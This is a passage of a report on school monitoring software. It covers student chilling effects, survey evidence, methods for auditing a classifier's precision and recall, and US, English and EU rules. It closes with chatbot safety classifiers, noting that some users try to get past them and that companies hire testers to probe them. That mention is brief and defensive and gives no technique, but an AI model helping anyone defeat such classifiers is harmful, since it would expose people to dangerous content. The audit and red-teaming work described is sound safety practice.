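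### Support for monitoring depends on its purpose and hours

Many students support monitoring for particular purposes. In the 2022 poll by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 78% were comfortable with schools using it to find urgent threats to others, and 66% with using it to identify a mental health crisis. Only 29% thought it was unfair for schools to monitor the devices they provide. A third said an adult had contacted them or someone they knew about their mental health because of monitoring. More than half of teachers reported referrals to counsellors or similar staff.

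In the poll, 71% of students were comfortable with monitoring on school devices during the school day, but only 30% were comfortable with it at all hours. Among parents, the figures were 77% and 53%. A school that monitors only during the school day would probably lose less of its students' trust, but it would miss a message like the one Madi Cholka typed at night in Neosho.

Students also cared who would read the alerts, and while 68% accepted school counsellors, 35% accepted monitoring company staff. At some of these companies, staff are the first to read a flagged message. A school that wants students to write openly could therefore send non-urgent alerts straight to a counsellor, though it would lose the company's filtering of false alarms.

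Support has also weakened. According to Education Week (2023), the share of students who thought the benefits of monitoring outweighed the risks fell from 63% in 2021–22 to 52% a year later. Among parents, the share fell from 63% to 55%.

### What a student's own account can't show

The poll questions combine behaviour with its cause. To agree that they don't share their true thoughts because of monitoring, students have to know what they would have written without it. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which would make the chilling effect look larger. The effect would look smaller if the students who distrust surveillance most avoid saying so online, as they may.

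The questions also don't separate a chilling effect from deterrence. A student who is "more careful" about searches may have stopped looking for pornography or for answers to a test. The 78% therefore includes changes the school wanted, and perhaps only a small share concerns searches for help. In the same poll, 66% of teachers thought monitored students were less likely to visit websites that might help them, but teachers can only guess at that.

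*I never knew what Provena did* (2026) reports much lower figures for one specific tool. It surveyed students in an introductory programming course about Provena, software that records how they write their code so that they can prove it is their own work. Only 22% felt pressure from the recording, and 14% said it made them less willing to experiment or make mistakes. Their most common worry was that the software would misjudge them. A programming exercise is far less private than a search about self-harm, so the low figures may not apply to monitoring software. But the students' worry about being misjudged suggests that false alarms could cause some of the chilling effect. If so, a more accurate classifier would also make students more open.

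AI-writing detectors seem to have a similar effect. Researchers at Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving heard from students who deliberately scaled back their best work because they feared being falsely accused of using AI, according to ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust between students* (2026). The article gives no count of these students. A teacher reading their essays would see weaker writing but not the reason for it.

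Students can also hold back when there is no monitoring software. In interviews for *Using Human-Centered Design Strategies to Identify Unmet Adolescent Sexual Health Wants*, teenagers described school as an uncomfortable place to ask about sexual health, partly because staff could treat a question outside health class as misconduct. A survey at a monitored school will pick up that reluctance along with any caused by the software.

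### Records of what people did

Stronger evidence comes from records of behaviour before and after people learned that someone might be watching. The best-known examples are from outside schools. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Penney's *Chilling Effects* found a significant, immediate decline in traffic to Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics after the news. The Intercept (2016) reported that views of terrorism-related articles, including ones that mentioned "car bomb" or "Taliban", fell by 20%.

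Readers might have been losing interest in such subjects anyway, so Penney also looked at a presumably safer group of articles, about US government security forces. Views of those articles fell much less over the same period, according to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*. The same article mentions surveys showing a sharp rise in the use of privacy-protecting browsers, so some readers may have moved elsewhere instead of giving up on these subjects.

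The effect on Google searches was smaller, a drop of about 5%. Catherine Tucker and a co-author who ran a privacy campaign group collected 282 search terms, partly from a Department of Homeland Security watch list, and had them independently rated. Tucker had expected no change, as she explains in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. The statistics blog StatsChat, in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), points out that the drop appeared in the United States but not in other countries, and calls reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

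These studies show that some people change what they read when they feel watched, but most carry on as before. The effect could be larger in a school, because an adult reading about al-Qaeda at home ran almost no risk of a visit from an agent, whereas a student who searches for ways to die may well get a visit from a counsellor or a police officer. But most American teenagers also have a phone, so more of the change in schools is likely to be displacement, with students searching on their phones instead.

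*Smart technology in the classroom* (2020), a research review, describes a survey in which students who didn't know what their institution's surveillance involved still regulated their own behaviour heavily. A vague warning may therefore lead students to avoid more subjects than the software flags.

Monitoring can also have the opposite effect, as with the Neosho students who set off alerts on purpose. Surveys that measure only holding back would miss these students, so a fair study would count both groups.

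### Monitoring at home

A teenager who doesn't know about a monitoring app has no reason to hold back, so secret monitoring may catch more at first. But parents can rarely act on an alert without revealing how they found out. The teenager will then know that the parents were secretly reading the messages, and may go on suspecting them even after they remove the app.

If parents tell a teenager about the monitoring before it starts, the teenager may move some conversations to another device. But the family can then agree on what the app covers, who will see an alert and what will happen after one. After the first month, parents can also ask whether there is anything the teenager now avoids typing, and perhaps turn off a monitoring category if the caution it causes outweighs its benefit.

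The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends alternatives to parental control apps, mainly an online safety plan that the family draws up together. The plan sets rules about content and includes steps for the child to take after coming across something upsetting. The Academy mainly argues that teenagers need to learn to manage risks themselves, which is harder if software does it for them. It points out that 89% of the features on parental safety apps support parental control and only 11% help teenagers regulate their own behaviour.

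That 89% is a count of features and doesn't measure results. One feature that helps a teenager pause before sending a message might do more good than ten that block websites. The Academy also says that close relationships between parents and children are linked to less risk-taking online. The link could run both ways, since it is easier to stay close to a teenager who takes few risks. The Academy acknowledges that household rules can reduce screen time but don't seem to reduce exposure to risky content.

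The Academy gave its advice in response to a parent's question about inappropriate content for children aged 10 to 15. The parent of a 16-year-old who has just come home from hospital after a suicide attempt could reasonably give more weight to an immediate alert. Even then, the Academy's advice to combine any monitoring with open communication makes sense, because some of the MMGuardian parents thought an alert had damaged their child's trust.

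University students also seem to prefer asking for help themselves. *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026) found that they accepted offers of help but reacted strongly against the same help when it came because AI had sensed they were struggling. One called it "a little patronising". Others feared classmates would notice when the teacher came over. Younger teenagers may react differently, but a family or a school could offer both help on request and help prompted by AI, and see which children use.

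### A measurement in one district

A district about to buy monitoring software can measure its chilling effect by randomly choosing which schools start first. The district's web filter probably already records which pages students open, so the district can count visits to mental health and crisis pages before and after monitoring begins. An outside researcher should receive only the totals for each school.

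If visits fell from 50 to 40 per 1,000 students a week at the schools that start monitoring first, and from 50 to 48 at the others, monitoring would account for a drop of about 8 visits. The researcher should also count visits to harmless pages such as sports results, as Penney did with less sensitive articles, in case students are using school laptops less.

To tell a chilling effect from displacement, the researcher needs an anonymous survey that asks whether students looked for mental health help anywhere in the past month, including on their own phones. If the same share say yes at every school while visits to help sites on school laptops fall, students have moved to other devices. If fewer say yes at the monitored schools, some have stopped looking. The district should count threats separately, so that a fall in threats doesn't hide a fall in requests for help.

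Students might not answer a survey honestly if they suspect the school can trace their answers, but a technique called a list experiment reduces this problem. Half the students, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I listened to music on a school laptop". The other half see the same four plus "I avoided looking up help with a personal problem on a school laptop". Everyone reports only how many statements are true for them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of students avoided looking for help, and the researcher doesn't know which ones. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, and could be off by about 9 points even with 1,000 students in each half.

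The survey also needs about 900 students in each group to detect a fall from 20% to 15% in the share who looked for help, and perhaps 2,700 in each after allowing for similarities among students at the same school. A district of 10,000 students has about 5,400 in grades 6 to 12, so nearly all of them would have to answer. Smaller districts could run the study together.

Districts that already monitor students can't go back and study them before the software, but they can test how much it matters what they tell students about it. In the 2022 poll, about four in five students with a school device recalled signing a form for it, but only 39% of those remembered that the form covered online tracking. Half the schools, chosen at random, could keep the usual form. The others could explain on one page what the software scans and when, who reads the alerts, when staff call the police, and what kinds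 of essays and jokes have caused false alarms.

The anonymous survey would then show whether students who know the details hold back less or become better at avoiding the software. Staff can also repeat the rough recall estimate, using crises they learn about in other ways. If it falls from 10 in 40 students before the new notice to 4 in 40 afterwards, with the same settings, students in danger may have learned from the notice to write elsewhere. With so few students, the fall could be chance, so the district would need to pool data from several years or schools before changing the notice back.

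## Auditing a classifier while it is in use

A survey can show a district how monitoring changes what students write. To find out how often the software misjudges what they do write, the district needs an audit, which measures errors on its own traffic, at its own threshold and with the current version of the classifier. A district, a regulator or the seller could run one in eight steps:

1. Write down the claim to test and the definition of a real case.
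2. Log every flag and its outcome.
3. Have two people judge a random sample without knowing anyone else's verdict.
4. Estimate how many real cases the software missed.
5. Test the human reviewers.
6. Compare error rates between groups of students.
7. Repeat the main checks after each software update.
8. Publish the results.

### Fixing the claim and keeping the log

The auditor should write down the claim before seeing any data, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the definition that gives the better figure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. A school could use it to ask how many messages that show a student in danger the software leaves unflagged on school accounts each school year.

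A small change in the wording of a detection rate, such as "students caught" instead of "messages caught", can change the result. If a student writes ten messages that the software should flag and it flags one, it has caught 10% of the messages but 100% of the students.

The log has to cover every flag, including those that never reach the school. For each one, it should record the outcome, the score, the threshold, the version of the classifier and whether the seller's reviewers passed the flag on. The UK Safer Internet Centre, a partnership of online safety charities, also recommends logging every change to the system, so that nobody can alter it alone (*Appropriate Monitoring for Schools*, 2026). If alerts halve in March, a district with such a log can check whether someone raised the threshold in February.

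### Judging a sample blind

To estimate precision, the auditor draws 200 alerts at random and removes the students' names, the seller's categories and the school's verdicts. The auditor then mixes in 200 unflagged items and has two people, such as a clinician and a counsellor from another district, classify each item independently. The unflagged items keep these judges from assuming that the software flagged everything they read.

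Suppose both judges call 70 of the alerts real and 106 harmless, and disagree about the other 24. They agree on 88% of the alerts, but if each had called 41% of them real at random, they would still have agreed on about 52%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, the judges' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.88 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.75, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A much lower value would suggest that the definition of a real case is too vague to support any precision figure. Precision is 35% if both judges must call an alert real and 47% if one is enough, and the auditor should publish both numbers.

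Where a counsellor has spoken to the student, the auditor should report that verdict next to the judges'.

### Why misses are the hard part

Someone can check all the flags because the software lists them, but the misses are among the items it did not flag. Student Privacy Compass observed that companies claim to have flagged thousands of instances of self-harm content, but it could find no information on how many at-risk students their systems had missed.

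In the invented district with 90 million items a year, the classifier misses 90 of the 900 real cases. An auditor who reads 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged items has about one chance in 330 of seeing any of them. If the auditor finds none, then by the rule of three the true share of misses among unflagged items could still be as high as 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%, which is about 90,000 items. Finding none is therefore compatible with a recall of 90% and with a recall below 1%.

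Reading more items at random is impractical. To show that there are no more than 180 misses, the auditor would have to read 1.5 million items and find no misses among them. At ten seconds each, that would take about 4,200 hours, or two people reading children's private writing full-time for a year.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a hundredfold. By that standard, an auditor who finds no misses in 3,000 random items should report the total number of misses as unknown, and a seller should not advertise it as zero.

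### Reading the items just below the threshold

The classifier's scores make it much easier to find real cases that the software missed, because these are more likely to have scored just under the threshold than close to zero. The auditor can sort the unflagged items by score, take the 50,000 highest and read a random sample of 2,000.

If two of the 2,000 are real cases, each stands for 25 items in the band, which implies about 50 misses there. This estimate is rough because a count of two is compatible with a true average from about 0.24 to 7.2, and multiplying by 25 gives a range of roughly 6 to 180 misses. Reading 8,000 items and finding eight real cases would narrow the range to about 22 to 99.

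The auditor can then combine the estimate with the 810 cases the software caught, which gives a recall of 94%, with a range from 82% to 99%. But this counts only the misses just below the threshold, and 40 of the 90 misses in the invented district would be further down. The table shows the results if the auditor reads 2,000 items from each of three bands.

| Unflagged items, by score | Items in the band | Real cases among 2,000 read | Estimated misses | Plausible range |
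|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 2 | 50 | 6 to 180 |
| Next highest | 950,000 | 0 | 0 | Up to about 1,400 |
| All the rest | 88.9 million | 0 | 0 | Up to about 130,000 |

The audit measures near misses fairly well but provides almost no information about the messages with the lowest scores. These are probably messages whose meaning the classifier can't detect at all, such as those that use new slang, hints or private codes.

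A second classifier of a different kind can help find cases the first one missed. Suppose it finds 700 real cases in the year's messages, and the first classifier had flagged 650 of them, a recall of 93%. That probably still overstates the first classifier's recall on all real cases, because the two classifiers often miss the same hints.

These audits require the seller to share scores for unflagged items. According to Student Privacy Compass, some monitoring software keeps everything it scans, but other products keep only what they flag. Sellers of products that keep only flagged items would have to save a random sample of scored items for the auditor for a few weeks and then delete it.

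### Tracing known crises and planting messages

Two further checks don't depend on the scores. The auditor can start from crises that the school learned about from friends, parents or a hospital, and trace each one back through the logs. In the earlier example, a school knew of 40 and the software had sent an alert about 10 of them. Tracing the other 30 might give this result:

| What happened | Students |
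|---|---|
| The school received an alert | 10 |
| The software flagged a message, but the seller's reviewers discarded it | 3 |
| The student wrote about it on a school account, but the software did not flag it | 7 |
| The student wrote nothing about it on a school account | 20 |

The classifier flagged 13 of the 20 students whose messages it could see, a recall of 65%. It could not see the messages in the other half of the crises, so a better classifier could not have caught them. A district that knew only the 10-in-40 figure might spend its money on the wrong improvement. As before, the method covers only crises that somebody noticed.

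The auditor can also plant test messages on accounts set up for the purpose, as a parent can at home. In a school, this tests the whole process, from the classifier to the person on duty at night. The reviewers should not know which accounts are tests, but one manager at the seller should, and that manager should be able to stop a police wellness check.

### Reviewers, groups and updates

In the invented district, the seller's reviewers discard about 81,000 flags a year, 40 of which are real. Reading 2,000 discarded flags would turn up about one real case, too few to measure how often reviewers miss them. A better test is to slip 100 previously confirmed messages into their queue over several weeks, with names and details changed. If the reviewers discard five, they are missing about 5% of real cases, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Some of the test messages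 should arrive in a busy week, such as when classes are reading *Romeo and Juliet*, because tired reviewers probably make more mistakes.

An auditor comparing precision between two groups of students needs about 120 judged alerts from each group to reliably tell 30% from 15%. Comparing recall is harder because there are few known misses to divide between the groups. The auditor can instead have speakers of, for example, English, Spanish and a Black dialect each write a version of the same message, then plant the versions and see which ones the software flags.

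Sorting alerts by ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation means handling sensitive data. In the European Union, a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act widened the legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Auditors may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary. They must consider synthetic or less sensitive data first, restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it promptly. The amendment does not require anyone to look for bias.

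Error rates can change whenever the seller changes the software. Gaggle retrains its models every four to eight weeks, so a yearly audit would cover only one of 6 to 13 versions. Between full audits, the auditor can send a fixed set of messages through test accounts after each update. About 200 real cases are enough to detect a fall in recall from 90% to 80%. The seller must not see the set, or it could train the next model on it. The auditor should also count flags before and after each update, because a score of 0.83 may mean something different in the new version, and many more items could pass an unchanged threshold.

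The published results should include the counts behind each percentage, the range, the definition of a real case, the threshold and the version. The auditor should leave out any group so small that readers could recognise a child. A regulator that audited several sellers at once could publish all their results on the same day, so no company would suffer for being the first to admit its mistakes.

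### What stands in the way

An auditor can carry out all eight steps using scores, version numbers and the total number of items scanned, without the code or the training data. Sellers often object that an audit would expose trade secrets, as Gaggle did when Budington asked about its software in Lawrence, but a confidentiality agreement can protect the information the auditor needs.

The privacy of minors is a better objection. Auditing 2,000 unflagged items means that strangers read things nobody had a reason to look at. The auditor can remove names, limit the number of readers and delete the sample afterwards. But the sample can't be completely anonymous, because the real cases in it are children who may need help, and someone at the school must be able to identify them the same day. The items should also be recent, since a counsellor can do little with a cry for help that is months old.

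The US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act gives parents and students rights over education records. When Student Privacy Compass wrote its report after the pandemic, there was no federal guidance on how that law applies alongside the one that requires schools to monitor, so a cautious district lawyer could advise against an audit. Privacy can also be an excuse, as a federal judge found in the dispute over the Lawrence records.

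Sellers also tend to judge their own products. In the UK, monitoring companies fill in a checklist showing how their product meets the national definitions, and the UK Safer Internet Centre publishes the completed forms (*Provider checklists*). Smoothwall (2026), for instance, assessed its own Smoothwall Monitor in March 2026. These forms help schools compare features, but they don't replace an independently measured error rate. The EDDS Institute told a UK parliamentary committee that the education platforms it examined typically demonstrated compliance through documents and policy statements. Several could not produce evidence of basics such as a completed data protection assessment.

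### What the law requires now

The Children's Internet Protection Act requires American schools that receive certain federal funding to filter and monitor internet use, but does not set an acceptable error rate. Student Privacy Compass reported after the pandemic that the Federal Communications Commission had never published guidance on what monitoring under the Act must involve, and that some districts did very little while others did far more.

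States can add their own filtering and cyberbullying laws, so a district has to check whether its state requires any testing. The newest state laws on AI incidents don't help, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced AI models, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Both laws cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over AI.

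State money may offer more leverage. North Carolina, for example, set aside $1 million of pandemic relief for schools to buy Gaggle's products, and a legislature could make an audit a condition of such a grant. For now, the FTC's rule that advertisers need evidence for their claims is the main protection for American buyers. It doesn't help when a seller makes no claim about accuracy.

England has more detailed rules. Its statutory guidance, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, used to tell schools to review their filtering and monitoring "regularly". The 2026 edition requires a review at least once every academic year, led by a senior member of staff, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *KCSiE 2026*. The Department for Education's *KCSIE 2026* (2026) requires the review to include recorded checks that filtering works on all internet-connected devices.

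The Department for Education's *Filtering and monitoring* standard adds that schools should repeat the review after major software updates. They should log who checked what and when, get immediate reports of high-risk incidents, and record their response to each incident and the outcome. A school that keeps these records properly already has most of an audit log.

But neither document requires a school to calculate precision or recall, or a seller to disclose them. The standard recommends tools for testing whether a filter blocks illegal and adult websites, but none for testing whether monitoring software detects a message about suicide. The UK Safer Internet Centre does say schools should understand how to report false positives and false negatives to their provider. It describes its 2026 update as a shift from "having systems in place" to demonstrating that they are effective (*Appropriate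 Filtering and Monitoring*, 2026). Its *Summary of proposed changes for the 2026 definitions* (2026) also warns against tests that give false assurance.

The centre has accredited filtering products since 2024, but not monitoring products, so it advises that schools "still need to test and review what they use" (reposted by Powell in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*).

In November 2026 the Department for Education proposed a certification scheme for education technology, which it would run itself and could make compulsory if too few companies join (Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*). The scheme would cover filtering tools and focus on whether products meet safety requirements. The consultation closes on 4 February 2027 (UK Safer Internet Centre (2026), *DfE Launches Consultation into Certification Scheme for EdTech and AI Products*). Until then, anyone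 can ask for the scheme to cover the error rates of monitoring software.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the evidence an audit would produce, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Sellers of those systems will have to state their accuracy in the instructions for use, monitor how they perform after sale and report serious incidents. Schools that use them will have to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

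These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless the seller substantially modifies them, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the seller retrains a product every few weeks, its exemption will depend largely on whether regulators count retraining as a substantial modification.

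It is also unclear how many school products the Act will apply to. Its list of high-risk uses in education includes detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests, which covers exam-monitoring software and perhaps AI-writing detectors used on exams. Self-harm alerts are not on the list. Even for the education uses that are listed, sellers generally assess their own compliance. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that the Act prescribes no method for analysing performance after sale, and that no validated method exists.

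| | What schools or sellers must do | Evidence of errors | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Children's Internet Protection Act | Schools with certain federal funding must filter and monitor | None | Now |
| England, statutory guidance and standards | Schools review their systems every academic year and record checks | Incidents and outcomes, but no error rates | Now |
| European Union, AI Act | Sellers of high-risk systems state accuracy and monitor performance | Accuracy figures, but no set method for measuring them in use | From 2 December 2027 |

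### Contract terms

A school in any of these places can ask for more in its contract. In EdTech Magazine's *How To Manage AI Feature Creep in K–12 Ed Tech* (2026), Tom Ashley, a former school technology chief who now works for the supplier CDW, advises districts to require notice before a vendor adds AI to a product they have already bought. He also recommends giving someone the authority to pause a rollout. For monitoring software, a contract could also provide that:

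- the seller announces each new model and each change to the threshold, and keeps the old version available while the district tests the new one
- the seller hands over scores, version numbers and the total number of items scanned
- the seller saves a sample of unflagged items for the auditor and then deletes it
- the district may plant test messages without warning the reviewers
- the district may publish the results, and may leave without penalty if precision or recall falls below an agreed figure
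- the district keeps its logs when the contract ends.

A small district probably can't get all of this from a large company. A group of districts buying together, or a state negotiating for all of them, would have a better chance. The districts could also share the cost of the clinicians who judge the samples.

### Classifiers on chatbot conversations

AI companies run classifiers on chatbot conversations to detect self-harm, violence and attempts to misuse the model. Most of the same audit procedure applies to these classifiers. The companies can read samples just below the threshold, have two people judge them blind, slip known cases into their reviewers' queues and run a fixed test set on every new version. They can do this without anyone's permission because they already hold the scores, the logs and the whole conversation.

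Misses are easier to find in some chatbot conversations than in school documents because real cases are more common. Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 1% of the conversations they read from the Ash mental-health chatbot. If a classifier missed 15% of those, 2,000 randomly chosen conversations would contain about three misses. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a classifier with 90% recall would miss about one case per 20,000 messages, compared with one per million in the invented district. OpenAI's estimate relies on its own detection methods, though, so the true share could be higher.

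A school counsellor can talk to a flagged student, but a chatbot company usually can't find out what happened to a user after a conversation. It rarely knows who the user is, and learns of a death mainly from relatives, lawyers or the press. It therefore can't easily search its logs for the conversations that came before known crises. Its clinicians can judge how dangerous a conversation sounds, but they can't tell from that whether the user was at risk.

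Some users also try hard to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A student can avoid school monitoring by using a phone, but someone who wants a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has to defeat the classifier. Recall on ordinary traffic is a poor measure of how well the classifier catches such users, so companies also need testers who try to get past it.

Public reports are a poor substitute for the companies' own data. Mengesha and colleagues searched an incident database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users, or failed to discourage them. They found two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Only six of the twelve matching reports for 2025 concerned individual people, and the rest were safety tests or summaries covering many conversations. The increase mostly reflects a change in what people reported.

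Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate the harm and the amount of use separately. If harmful conversations doubled while use tripled, the rate of harm would fall by a third, even though there were more victims. School districts could similarly divide their number of alerts by the number of items scanned.

Few published figures come from real use. Slingshot AI has provided some for Ash, but OpenAI's help page has none for its alerts to parents.

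In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that classifiers designed to block help with weapons raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real traffic. That figure is a rough upper limit on the share of harmless requests the classifiers wrongly blocked, but it doesn't measure precision or recall. Anthropic looked for misses by paying outsiders to try to get past the classifiers.
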